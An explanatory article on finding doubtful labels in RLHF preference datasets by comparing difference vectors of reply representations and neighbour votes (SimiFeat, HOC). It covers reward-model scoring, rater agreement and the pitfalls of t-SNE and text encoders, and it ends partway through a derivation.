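# Using representation overlap to detect inconsistent labels in human preference data

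## Preference labels, reward models and the meaning of overlap

Human preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two replies written by a language model, and a label recording which reply a human rater preferred. The reply that the label favours is the chosen reply, and the other is the rejected reply. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, which score replies and so guide the further training of chat assistants. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The rater preferred "What kind of running are you interested in?" to "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

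It is hard to know whether to trust that label, because both replies ask for details before offering a plan. The rater may have had a reason for the preference or may have chosen arbitrarily. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that, on average, these scored the two replies almost equally, with a gap of 0.0027. They class the pair as ambiguous. A developer who trains on the label still teaches the next model to treat one question as better than the other. Large datasets contain too many pairs to reread by hand, so researchers look for automatic ways to find labels worth rechecking. One way is to examine a model's internal representations of the replies and look for similar representations with opposite labels.

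### From choices to a reward

Preference labels became important through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors then compared replies from the model, and the developers trained a reward model to predict their choices. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. About 40 contractors did the labelling. They ranked four to nine replies at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

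*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its labels during live conversations. A crowd worker chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked one to continue with. In conversations about ordinary tasks, the worker chose the more helpful and honest reply. In a separate set, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also rated the strength of each preference. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest rating and gave all the others equal weight. The rater of the running pair must therefore have reported more than the weakest preference, but the reward model gets no information about how much more. Each choice came only from the person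 holding the conversation, so there is no second rater's label to compare it with.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each reply gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

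A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The score of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected reply is the reward margin, m. Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(m)$$

which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.31 at a margin of −1. The slope of this curve matters for anyone worried about bad labels. Its size is σ(−m), so a pair that the model already gets right by a margin of 1 pulls on the scores with a force of 0.27, while a pair that it gets wrong by the same amount pulls with 0.73. Labels that contradict the general run of the data therefore have the most influence per pair. That is useful when they correct the model and costly when they are mistakes.

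Suppose that a share p of raters prefers A to B. Under this formula, the average loss over all raters is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals p. If p is one half, the best difference is zero whether every rater is nearly indifferent or half of them firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B, so the reward model's scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

Reward model scores can predict raters' choices well. Bai and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with actual choices and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This comparison measures how well the models predict raters like those who supplied the data, not whether those raters chose well.

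### What the score leaves out

A language model encodes a text as a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and this list (a vector) is the text's representation. To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes the same design in recent reward models. The score is thus a linear read-out of the representation h. The model multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

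$$r = w \cdot h + b, \qquad m = w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

The constant b cancels in the margin, leaving the dot product of the weight vector w and the difference vector, which is the representation of one reply minus that of the other. If representations have 4,096 entries, w defines a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and differences at right angles to it do not affect the margin. Two replies can therefore differ in tone, length and accuracy, have representations that are far apart, and still get the same score.

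Bai and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with errors, including a claim that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer, although the admission was better. The scores alone don't show whether the models failed to encode the errors or encoded them in a direction to which w gives no weight. Examining the representations could help to separate these explanations.

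### How often raters agree

Agreement rates in early RLHF projects gave good reason to expect many doubtful labels. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not. Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone.

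Two raters can agree equally often whether many of their labels are wrong or none are. If every pair has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 75.5% of the time, two raters will agree on 63% of pairs, and about a quarter of the labels will be errors. Two raters will also agree on 63% of pairs if nobody ever makes a mistake but people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 74%.

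Early evidence is mixed on whether people judge responses by the same standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a project in which researchers, choosing among four options, agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. Random errors could explain that gap only if the labellers made far more of them than the researchers did; a difference in standards is at least as plausible. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out labellers, only slightly below the 72.4% for those in the training group, which suggests that these labellers largely shared a standard. However, OpenAI had picked them with a screening test, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

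Leading developers still use human preference labels in 2026, though outsiders cannot tell how much. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, while OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions human-made data but not preference labels. Some developers now leave the scoring to AI judges that write out an assessment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that is calibrated with fresh human labels. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has replaced the single-number reward model with one that follows a rubric.

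### What overlap is, and what could cause it

Overlap is a region of representation space where similar items have opposite labels. The items may be single replies or pairs of replies. Single replies overlap when, for example, a plot shows a dataset's chosen and rejected replies mixed together. To see how pairs can overlap, suppose two users ask for a running plan, and each time reply A asks for details while reply B gives a plan immediately. The two difference vectors, found by subtracting B's representation from A's, will probably be close together. If one rater preferred A and the other preferred B, the pairs overlap.

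One possible cause is a wrong label, which a rater gives because of a slip, a misreading or a factual mistake and would withdraw if shown the error. Bai and colleagues report that their crowd workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A rater who chose such a reply because it seemed to cite a source would presumably withdraw the label after clicking the link.

Overlap can also come from a pair so evenly matched that the same rater may choose differently on another occasion. The two questions about running look like such a pair. If the rater had picked the other question a week later, neither choice would have been a mistake, and correcting either label would achieve nothing.

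Other pairs are contested, meaning that different raters hold stable and opposite preferences. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religion, and one reply tells a mild joke while the other politely declines. Some raters will always prefer the joke, and others the refusal. Showing them their labels again would change nothing, because each label already matches its rater's view.

The remaining possible cause of overlap is that the representation misses the difference that mattered to the raters. For example, two explanations of the Electoral College might be identical except that one gives the number of electors as 538 and the other as 270. A rater who knows that 538 is correct has an excellent reason to prefer the first, but a representation that mainly encodes topic, tone and length will place the two replies very close together. The overlap then comes from a flaw in the representation,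 and a researcher who took it as a sign of a bad label would discard a well-founded judgment.

### Error or information

On one view, common in research on learning from noisy labels, each pair has a true label and any departure from it is noise. Wang and colleagues describe human choices as a noisy representation of underlying truths. In their clearest example, a pair about how to study efficiently for a test, their ten reward models scored the rejected reply 5.86 points above the chosen one on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a 99.7% chance that a rater would pick the rejected reply, and they class the label as incorrect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) places the work of Bai and colleagues under an "evidence" model, which treats raters' judgments as evidence, and even thoughtful raters can be wrong. The largest reward model of Bai and colleagues agreed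 with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although it had learned from crowd workers' labels. This supports the noise view, because averaging over many independent errors would produce such a result. If the view is right, finding and correcting bad labels brings the reward model closer to what people really want.

The other view is that on many questions the spread of judgments is itself what should be learned. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that a count of how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, but that a judgment about whether a remark is sexist or political draws on the rater's background and beliefs, so they expect a distribution of answers rather than a single correct label. They describe a study of television violence whose designers pursued agreement so single-mindedly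 that *America's Funniest Home Videos* was put in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters agreed on categories that meant little to anyone who watched television. If preferences work like this, a developer who settles every disagreement in favour of the majority has decided whose preferences count, perhaps without noticing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem when they write that their method aligns a model to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Kraus and Kroll would still remove the errors that tired raters and unclear instructions produce, which occur in subjective tasks too, but would keep the disagreement that remains when people have understood the task and paid attention.

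## Choosing which representation to compare

Researchers need to check that an overlap comes from the judgments, and not from how they display or measure them, before asking whether it reflects mistakes or real disagreement. The observation behind the idea comes from a plot in which Wang and colleagues showed a reward model's features for chosen and rejected replies in two dimensions, using t-SNE, a method for displaying high-dimensional data. The chosen and rejected replies overlapped heavily, and the researchers concluded that the model failed to capture subtle differences between replies. They did not present the plot as evidence of bad labels.

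To improve the model they added a second training objective, SimCSE. The model encodes the same text twice, each time with a different random set of its units switched off, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly. The added loss falls when these two vectors are close together and the vectors of other texts are further away. A weight β sets its importance:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reward}} + \beta\, L_{\text{contrast}}$$

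After training with SimCSE, the plot showed less overlap, and language models trained against the new reward model did slightly better in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. SimCSE does not use preference labels, so the number of wrong labels in the dataset stayed the same. The amount of overlap in such a plot therefore depends on how the researchers trained the model, and it cannot serve as a measure of label quality.

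### What a t-SNE plot can show

t-SNE converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For each two points i and j it computes a value p, which is high if they are close in the original space. It then places the points on the page, computes a corresponding value q from their distances there, and moves them around to reduce the mismatch

$$D = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

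Putting true neighbours far apart makes this sum much larger, but putting distant points side by side makes it only slightly larger, so some of the overlap in a plot may be false.

A two-dimensional plot also has far less room than a space with thousands of dimensions. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that this crowding affects every method of plotting such data, not just t-SNE. If the points lie at random on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every one of them will land very close to some point that was originally a substantial distance away. Overlap can therefore appear in a plot without any overlap in the data. The theorem does not prove that this happened in the plot Wang and colleagues examined, because representations of replies are not random points.

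Clear gaps in a t-SNE plot can mislead too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that any plot with well-separated clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE result, even if the constant is large enough to make all the points nearly equidistant. So the tidier plot after SimCSE doesn't show how far apart the chosen and rejected replies actually were. The paper also shows that adding one point in the middle of two high-dimensional clusters can remove the cluster structure from the plot.

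Compact, well-separated clusters in the data generally appear as clusters in the plot, which is a proven strength of the method. The absence of visible clusters is much weaker evidence of how the data is structured. *iGAiVA* (2024) describes a plot of IT support tickets in which one category was widely scattered and another had broken into many small clumps, yet a classifier handled both fairly well, presumably because it had learned features that the plot did not show. A plot can suggest where to look, but researchers should measure distances in the original space to find out which items are neighbours.

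### Why single replies mislead

Exact distances do not solve the problem if the items compared are single replies. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, and the second measures quality. Prompt A has a chosen reply at (1, 5) and a rejected reply at (1, 3). Prompt B has a chosen reply at (1, 3) and a rejected reply at (1, 1). Both labels are right, and a reward model that outputs the second number ranks both pairs correctly with a margin of 2. But A's rejected reply and B's chosen reply are at the same point, so the chosen and rejected replies overlap. Comparing the pairs by their difference vectors (chosen minus rejected) removes the conflict, because both vectors are (0, 2).

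The mistake is to treat "rejected" as a property of a reply, when it only means that a rater liked the other reply better. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, give a real example of the damage. They wanted to estimate how many labels were wrong in several safety datasets, including Anthropic's harmlessness data. Their method works on single items, so they split each pair into two conversations, labelled the less harmful one "harmless" and the other one "harmful", and also added the final replies as separate items. They then estimated a noise matrix from the labels of neighbouring items:

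$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.502 & 0.498 \\ 0.502 & 0.498 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for an item's true class and the columns for its recorded label. Since the rows are identical, a truly harmless conversation was no more likely to be labeled "harmless" than a harmful one. The researchers trained two language models, BERT and GPT-2, to predict the split labels. They reached 49.7% and 50.3% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

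Zhu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the splitting, although the matrix taken literally would mean that Anthropic's labels were worthless. Each label describes a comparison between two conversations, so it loses its meaning when the pair is split. When both conversations are harmful, for example, one of them still gets the label "harmless". Comparing each conversation with its nearest neighbours probably made the result worse. Most conversations in a pair differ only in the last reply, so a conversation's closest neighbour will often be the other one in its pair, which always has the opposite label. Splitting does little harm to the Safe RLHF data, where every reply has its own safety label. There the same method estimated that 87.5% of one class and 89.3% of the other had the right label.

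### Building difference vectors

Preference pairs should therefore be compared with other preference pairs. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) represented each of 550,000 pairs by the difference between its two replies' vectors, then looked for the directions in which these difference vectors varied most. Any language model or reward model can supply the vectors. With vectors from a small reward model, scoring replies along one direction identified the preferred reply in 96.4% of test pairs about humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary score trained on the same data. Some of that gain is luck, because the figure is the best of 100 directions on a small test set. The gap is still large enough to suggest that difference vectors separate reasons for a preference that a single score merges.

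Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected reply from the chosen one. That is the natural choice for training, but it hides the conflicts that a label check is meant to find. For example, if a third prompt, C, has replies at (2, 4) and (2, 2), and the rater picked the worse one by mistake, chosen minus rejected is (0, −2), far from the (0, 2) of A and B. Every vector in the dataset also has the same label, "the first reply won", so no neighbour can have a conflicting label.

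The solution is to decide the order of the two replies without looking at the label, for example by tossing a coin. Call the replies A and B, and define

$$d = h_A - h_B, \qquad y = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the rater preferred A} \\ -1 & \text{if the rater preferred B} \end{cases}$$

If the better reply happens to come first for all three prompts, all three pairs have the difference vector (0, 2). Two are labeled +1 and the mislabeled one is labeled −1, so the conflict is now visible.

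The coin may also put the better reply second. The vector is then (0, −2), and a correct label is −1. This pair agrees with prompts A and B, but it is on the opposite side of the space and will not turn up among their neighbours. To prevent this, the researcher adds a mirror image of every pair, with both the vector and the label reversed:

$$(d, y) \;\longrightarrow\; (-d, -y)$$

Each pair now appears in both orders, so the result no longer depends on the coin flip. Wang and colleagues also included each difference together with its negative in one version of their contrastive training. Mirroring also makes the vectors average exactly zero, which the derivation by Luo and colleagues assumes. Subtracting the average from chosen-minus-rejected vectors would also make them average zero, but it would erase the direction in which chosen replies typically differ from rejected ones.

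A pair's neighbours must not include its own mirror, whose label is the opposite by design. Excluding other pairs from the same prompt is also sensible. When a rater ranks several replies, as OpenAI's contractors did, the difference between the first and third replies is the sum of the first-to-second and second-to-third differences. These pairs will tend to support each other, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they all come from one person's ranking.

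Mirroring has a side effect on replies that are nearly identical. The squared distance from one difference vector to another, and to that other vector's mirror, differ by

$$\lVert d_i + d_j \rVert^2 - \lVert d_i - d_j \rVert^2 = 4\, d_i \cdot d_j$$

If the two replies have almost the same representation, d_i is close to zero and so is the right-hand side. Every neighbour is then about as close as its mirror, which has the opposite label. For example, a pair at (0, 2) is 0.3 from a neighbour at (0, 2.3) and 4.3 from that neighbour's mirror. A pair at (0, 0.1) is also 0.3 from a neighbour at (0, 0.4), but only 0.5 from that neighbour's mirror. Pairs like this will have roughly equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing neighbours even if no rater made a mistake.

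This affects pairs where a small change matters a lot, such as the two Electoral College explanations. If the representation barely changes with the number of electors, the neighbours will be mixed even if the label is well founded. Comparing only the directions of the vectors avoids this effect, but the direction of a very short vector may reflect mostly incidental wording. It is safer to record the length of each difference vector and treat mixed neighbours around a short vector as a sign that the representation cannot separate the replies.

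### Text encoders

The vectors can come from a general text encoder, which places passages with similar meanings close together. Encoders take little compute to run and usually haven't been trained on the labels being tested. However, two texts can be about the same thing and still appeal to people with opposite preferences. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) measured how much this matters, using statements from online deliberation platforms, where people write opinions and rate those of others.

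Each test item was a triplet containing a participant's own statement, one the participant rated higher, and one the participant rated lower. An encoder got the triplet right if it placed the participant's own statement closer to the higher-rated one. The best of four encoders was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model then rewrote participants' statements to make 875 harder triplets, in which one comparison statement kept the original wording but reversed the stance, and the other kept the stance but used different words. Accuracy fell to 48.3% for the best encoder and 6.3% for the worst.

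In one of these triplets, a participant wrote that "it" should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The best encoder gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 to a version with both claims reversed and 0.82 to a secular argument in different words. The encoder that Zhu and colleagues used for all their datasets, all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 8.2% on the hard triplets, so when wording and stance conflicted, it nearly always rated the text with similar wording as closer.

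Blair and colleagues compared single statements. Subtracting one reply's vector from another's would cancel some of the wording the replies share, which may reduce the problem, but it cannot restore a distinction that the encoder barely makes. If changing "legal" to "illegal" hardly moves a vector, the difference vector will be short and its neighbours mixed, for the reason just given.

### The layers of a language model

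Representations can also come from a language model's internal layers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the representations of 100 chosen and 100 rejected replies at five depths of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The replies came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by an AI judge. On average, replies with the same label had more similar representations than replies with opposite labels, and the gap grew with depth. In the deepest of the five layers, replies with more similar representations also tended to get more similar scores from a separate reward model.

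These results make later layers a better starting point than early ones. They only weakly support a neighbour check, though, because they are averages over single replies, and individual items can overlap heavily even when the averages clearly differ. Agreement with an AI judge's labels also does not guarantee agreement with human labels.

A reply has one vector per token (a word or part of a word), and these have to be reduced to a single vector. Huang and colleagues averaged over the prompt and the reply together. In a model that processes text from left to right, the prompt's vectors are the same for both replies, so including them dilutes the difference. If the replies differ in length, the prompt's contribution also doesn't cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, which adds a length-dependent component to the difference vector. Averaging over the reply alone avoids both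 problems. Reward models usually use the vector of the last token, which is computed after the model has processed the whole prompt and reply.

### What a reward model adds and loses

Training a reward model should bring out the features that matter to raters, but it can evidently discard information too. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze many models and trained a simple classifier on each one's last-token vector. In telling harmful replies from harmless ones, the classifier reached 77.1% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 82.0% and 83.2% with two reward models of the same family and size. It reached only 54.5% with a small reward model from the Gemma family, against 68.7% with an ordinary Gemma model of similar size. A second, larger reward model also scored exactly 54.5%, which suggests that in both cases the classifier just predicted the more common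 answer.

Even a strong reward model may rely on features that have little to do with what a reply says. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes an attack in which GPT-4o replaced a few influential words in both replies with synonyms, and repeated this until the reward model reversed its preference. The meaning stayed the same, so the rater's choice should not have changed. If small changes in wording can reverse the model's preference for a pair, the pair's neighbours in the model's representation space may also depend on wording.

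The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the altered pairs from the originals, using the size of the difference between the two replies in each feature. The classifier was right 50.9% of the time on Anthropic's harmlessness data when it used the raw activations of a leading reward model. When they repeated the test with a sparse autoencoder, accuracy rose to 94.6%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Each number tends to correspond to a more specific feature than a raw activation does.

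The raw vectors evidently mixed features that the autoencoder separated, so distances between raw vectors may hide differences that matter. But the experiment did not involve bad labels, and GPT-4o had rewritten every altered pair, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. The method also ignores the sign of each difference, so it cannot distinguish a pair from the same pair with the responses swapped. Using sparse features to check labels would require restoring the sign.

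Length is an easier nuisance to isolate. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct answers to school mathematics problems in a short and a long version, averaged the reward model's vectors for each, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed this direction from each representation:

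$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

Across a broad set of test replies, this subtraction cut the correlation between length and reward in an older reward model from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models instead penalised long answers even when they were correct, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length. The same subtraction works on difference vectors, and would stop pairs from becoming neighbours merely because the first reply is longer in both.

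Removing the length direction does not always help. If a rater chose the shorter reply because they wanted a brief answer, their label was reasonable, but it may look arbitrary without that direction. It makes more sense to run the neighbour check both with and without the direction and see which pairs change. This comparison is not possible for every bias. Fein and colleagues found that no single direction captured a reward model's tendency to favour replies that agree with the user, and that removing the best candidate also made the model worse at endorsing users who were right.

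### When the model has already seen the labels

A reward model trained on the dataset under test has the most relevant training, but it may have memorised the labels it is supposed to help check. Consider prompt C again, whose recorded label is wrong. At first, its difference vector lies close to those of A and B, so the conflict between their labels is easy to detect. Because the model's prediction for C disagrees with the recorded label, C has a large effect on training. The model may learn to use an unusual feature of C, such as a rare word, to shift its vector to a place where the recorded label fits. A neighbour check would then find no conflict. *CleanRM* (2026) derives a similar result for labels on single replies: where corruption is likely, the corrupted labels dominate the training signal and push the model to memorise them.

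In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted an existing method called LoRe to difference vectors from a frozen reward model and the choices of 200 people. LoRe gives each person a different mixture of a few shared scoring directions. It got 99.5% of the training pairs right but only 61% of new ones, while the original reward model got 64% without any fitting. A version that penalised large weights got 72.5% of the training pairs and 67% of new ones right, so LoRe's near-perfect fit to the training pairs was mostly memorisation.

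In this experiment, only the scoring directions could change, and the vectors were fixed. Ordinary reward-model training also adjusts the layers underneath, so it has far more freedom to memorise and can move the neighbouring vectors. Wang and colleagues also saw signs of memorisation. Their standard reward model did better than their denoised versions on validation pairs with the original human labels, but its accuracy fluctuated widely on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled, and they concluded that it was fitting the noise.

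The usual safeguard is to examine each pair with a model that wasn't trained on it. A researcher can divide the dataset into five parts, train a reward model on four of them, use it to encode and score the fifth, and repeat this for each part. A pair's label then cannot influence its vector or its margin. Related pairs must stay in the same part, because training on one version of a conversation partly exposes the model to the others. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns for this reason. In Anthropic's data, where later turns repeat the earlier ones, it would be better to hold out whole conversations.

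The five models will each arrange their vectors differently, so vectors from different models can't be compared, and the same model has to encode a held-out pair and its possible neighbours. Those neighbours can be training pairs, whose vectors may have shifted during training to fit their labels, or other held-out pairs, which avoid that problem but are only a quarter as numerous. A reward model trained on different data would avoid the extra training runs, but its training data need checking because public collections often reuse the same sources. For example, the 550,000 pairs that Luo and colleagues used include HH-RLHF.

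Holding pairs out prevents a model from memorising their labels, but the model can still learn habits that many raters share. For example, a model trained on four fifths of the data can learn to reward broken web addresses and then reproduce the same labelling mistake in the held-out fifth. Vectors from a model with no preference training can help because the habit has not shaped them, although the labels of neighbouring pairs will still reflect it.

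None of these studies compared sources of representations on the task of finding bad preference labels, so the evidence for choosing one is indirect. It favours using a held-out reward model as the main source and the later layers of a chat model as a second check, with mirrored difference vectors for both.

| Source of the vectors | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| General text encoder | Cheap, and usually independent of the labels | Often follows wording where it conflicts with stance |
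| Later layers of a chat model | Needs no training on the labels, and encodes much of the content | Much of the vector may have nothing to do with preference |
| Reward model trained on the labels under test | Emphasises what these raters rewarded | May have memorised wrong labels and so hidden them |
| Reward model that never saw the pair | Has a similar emphasis, without memory of the pair's own label | Needs extra training runs, and repeats errors that many raters share |
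| Sparse features of a reward model | Separates features that raw vectors mix together | Needs an autoencoder, and lacks a test on wrong preference labels |

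## Finding suspect labels from their neighbours

Two pairs with similar difference vectors gave their raters a similar choice. If most raters in one region of the space chose one way and a single label goes the other way, that label is worth rereading. Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, built a detector called SimiFeat on this idea. They designed it for single items with class labels, such as photographs of animals. Adapted to preference pairs, the procedure has six steps:

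1. Compute a difference vector and a label for every pair, and add the mirror images.
2. Find each pair's k nearest neighbours, leaving out its own mirror image and any other pair from the same prompt.
3. Form the neighbours' vote, which is the share of them labelled +1 and the share labelled −1.
4. Score the recorded label against the vote.
5. Set a threshold for the score.
6. List the pairs that fall below it. These are the flagged pairs, which somebody still has to check.

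The score in step 4 is a cosine similarity. Let a be the share of neighbours whose labels agree with the recorded one, so that neighbour disagreement is 1 − a. Write the vote as the vector (a, 1 − a) and the recorded label as (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is

$$s = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a)^2}}$$

| Agreeing neighbours out of ten | Neighbour disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 / √0.82 = 0.99 |
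| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / √0.50 = 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 / √0.68 = 0.24 |

A score of 0.99 might belong to a pair in which one reply answers the user's question and the other ignores it. This rater preferred the answer, as did nearly everyone who faced that choice. A score of 0.71 would suit the HH-RLHF pair about a running routine, where both replies ask the user for details. Raters could easily split evenly between two such questions, and the vote then gives no reason to doubt or trust the label. A score of 0.24 could come from a rater who meant to choose the reply that answered the question but clicked on the other one. It could equally come from a rater who prefers a polite refusal to a joke about religion, in a region where most raters preferred the joke.

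With only two possible labels, the cosine rises whenever a rises, so it ranks pairs in the same order as neighbour disagreement. The cosine is useful when raters have more options, such as "about equal". Suppose one item's neighbours split 60/40/0 over three labels, and its own label is the one with 40%. Another item's neighbours split 34/33/33, and its label is the one with 34%. By raw share, the second item looks more suspect, although no other label has more support among its neighbours. The cosine is 0.55 for the first item and 0.59 for the second, so the first item, whose neighbours favour a different label, is checked first.

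### Clusterability and the number of neighbours

A vote among a pair's k nearest neighbours is informative only if they share the pair's true label, an assumption called clusterability. In SimiFeat, the assumption can fail for some share of items, δ, which grows with k because more distant neighbours are less likely to have the same label. Contested pairs violate the assumption more fundamentally because they have no single true label.

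More neighbours make the vote less vulnerable to chance but also bring in less relevant pairs. Zhu and colleagues quantify this trade-off with a lower bound on the probability that the vote is right. The bound multiplies the share of items that satisfy clusterability, 1 − δ, by the probability that most of the k + 1 labels (the neighbours' and the item's own) are correct. If 40% of labels are wrong, the probability of a correct majority is 0.54 with 5 neighbours and 0.83 with 20. If clusterability holds for 80% of items at k = 5, using 20 neighbours improves the bound only if clusterability still holds for at least 53% of items at k = 20.

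A larger neighbourhood helps less when fewer labels are wrong. At an error rate of 20%, five neighbours already give 0.90 and twenty give 0.999, so the larger neighbourhood stops being worthwhile once clusterability drops below about 72%. Zhu and colleagues used k = 10 in all their experiments. Ten is a reasonable starting point for preference pairs too, but it makes sense to repeat the check with 5 and 20 neighbours, because a flag that appears at only one setting is weak evidence.

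### Choosing a distance

SimiFeat measures nearness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If two difference vectors have a cosine of −0.9, the first vector and the mirror image of the second have a cosine of 0.9. A researcher can therefore rank the other pairs by the absolute value of the cosine and reverse the label of any pair whose cosine is negative. This gives the same result as adding all the mirror images, without doubling the dataset.

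Plain cosine similarity treats every entry of a vector as equally relevant. In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) show how this can change which label the nearest neighbour suggests. For example, suppose an item at (1, 0, 1) has label 1, an item at (0, 1, 0) has label 2, and a new item is at (0.8, 1, 0.7). The new item's cosine similarity is 0.73 with the first item and 0.69 with the second, so its nearest neighbour suggests label 1. If the third entry is mostly irrelevant and gets a weight of 0.1, the similarities become 0.64 and 0.77, and the nearest neighbour suggests label 2.

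To find suitable weights, they first transform the vectors so that their entries are uncorrelated. They then weight each entry by its mutual information with the recorded labels, which measures how much the entry helps to predict the label. Wrong labels weaken this measure, but they prove that one version of it still ranks the entries correctly, provided that mislabelling depends only on an item's true class and is not so common that it obscures the signal. On news articles encoded with the language model BERT, with few wrong labels added, the weighting reduced the error in the estimated mislabelling rates from 0.133 to 0.084. Weighting without first removing the correlations reduced it only to 0.127.

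The same approach could help with difference vectors, where tone, length and topic may take up many entries while the feature that decided the rater's choice may take up only a few. But if the weights come from the recorded labels, they emphasise whatever most raters rewarded, so a pair that a rater decided for an unusual but sensible reason will look even more like a mistake.

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

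The simplest threshold flags a pair whenever most of its neighbours' labels disagree with its own. SimiFeat instead estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many, starting with the lowest scores. The estimate comes from high-order consensus (HOC), an earlier method that Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) introduced in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*. HOC treats the recorded labels of an item and its two nearest neighbours as three noisy readings of one true label.

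In the simplest case, each label flips with the same probability e, independently of the others. An item and its neighbour share a true label, so their recorded labels disagree only if exactly one of them has flipped. The probability that the item's label flips and the neighbour's does not is e(1 − e), and the reverse is equally likely. The disagreement rate D is therefore

$$D = 2e(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}$$

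If neighbours disagree 32% of the time, then √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 and e = 0.2. The equation also has the solution e = 0.8, which the method rules out by assuming that labels are right more often than wrong. The same formula would apply to two raters judging the same pair. Anthropic's conversation data have only one label per pair, so the method uses the neighbour's label in place of a second rater's.

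HOC needs the third reading when one class flips more often than the other. Let p be the share of items whose true label is 1, let e₁ be the probability that a true 1 becomes a 2, and let e₂ be the probability of the reverse. If clusterability holds, then

$$P(1) = p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_2$$
$$P(1,1) = p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)e_2^2$$
$$P(1,1,1) = p(1-e_1)^3 + (1-p)e_2^3$$

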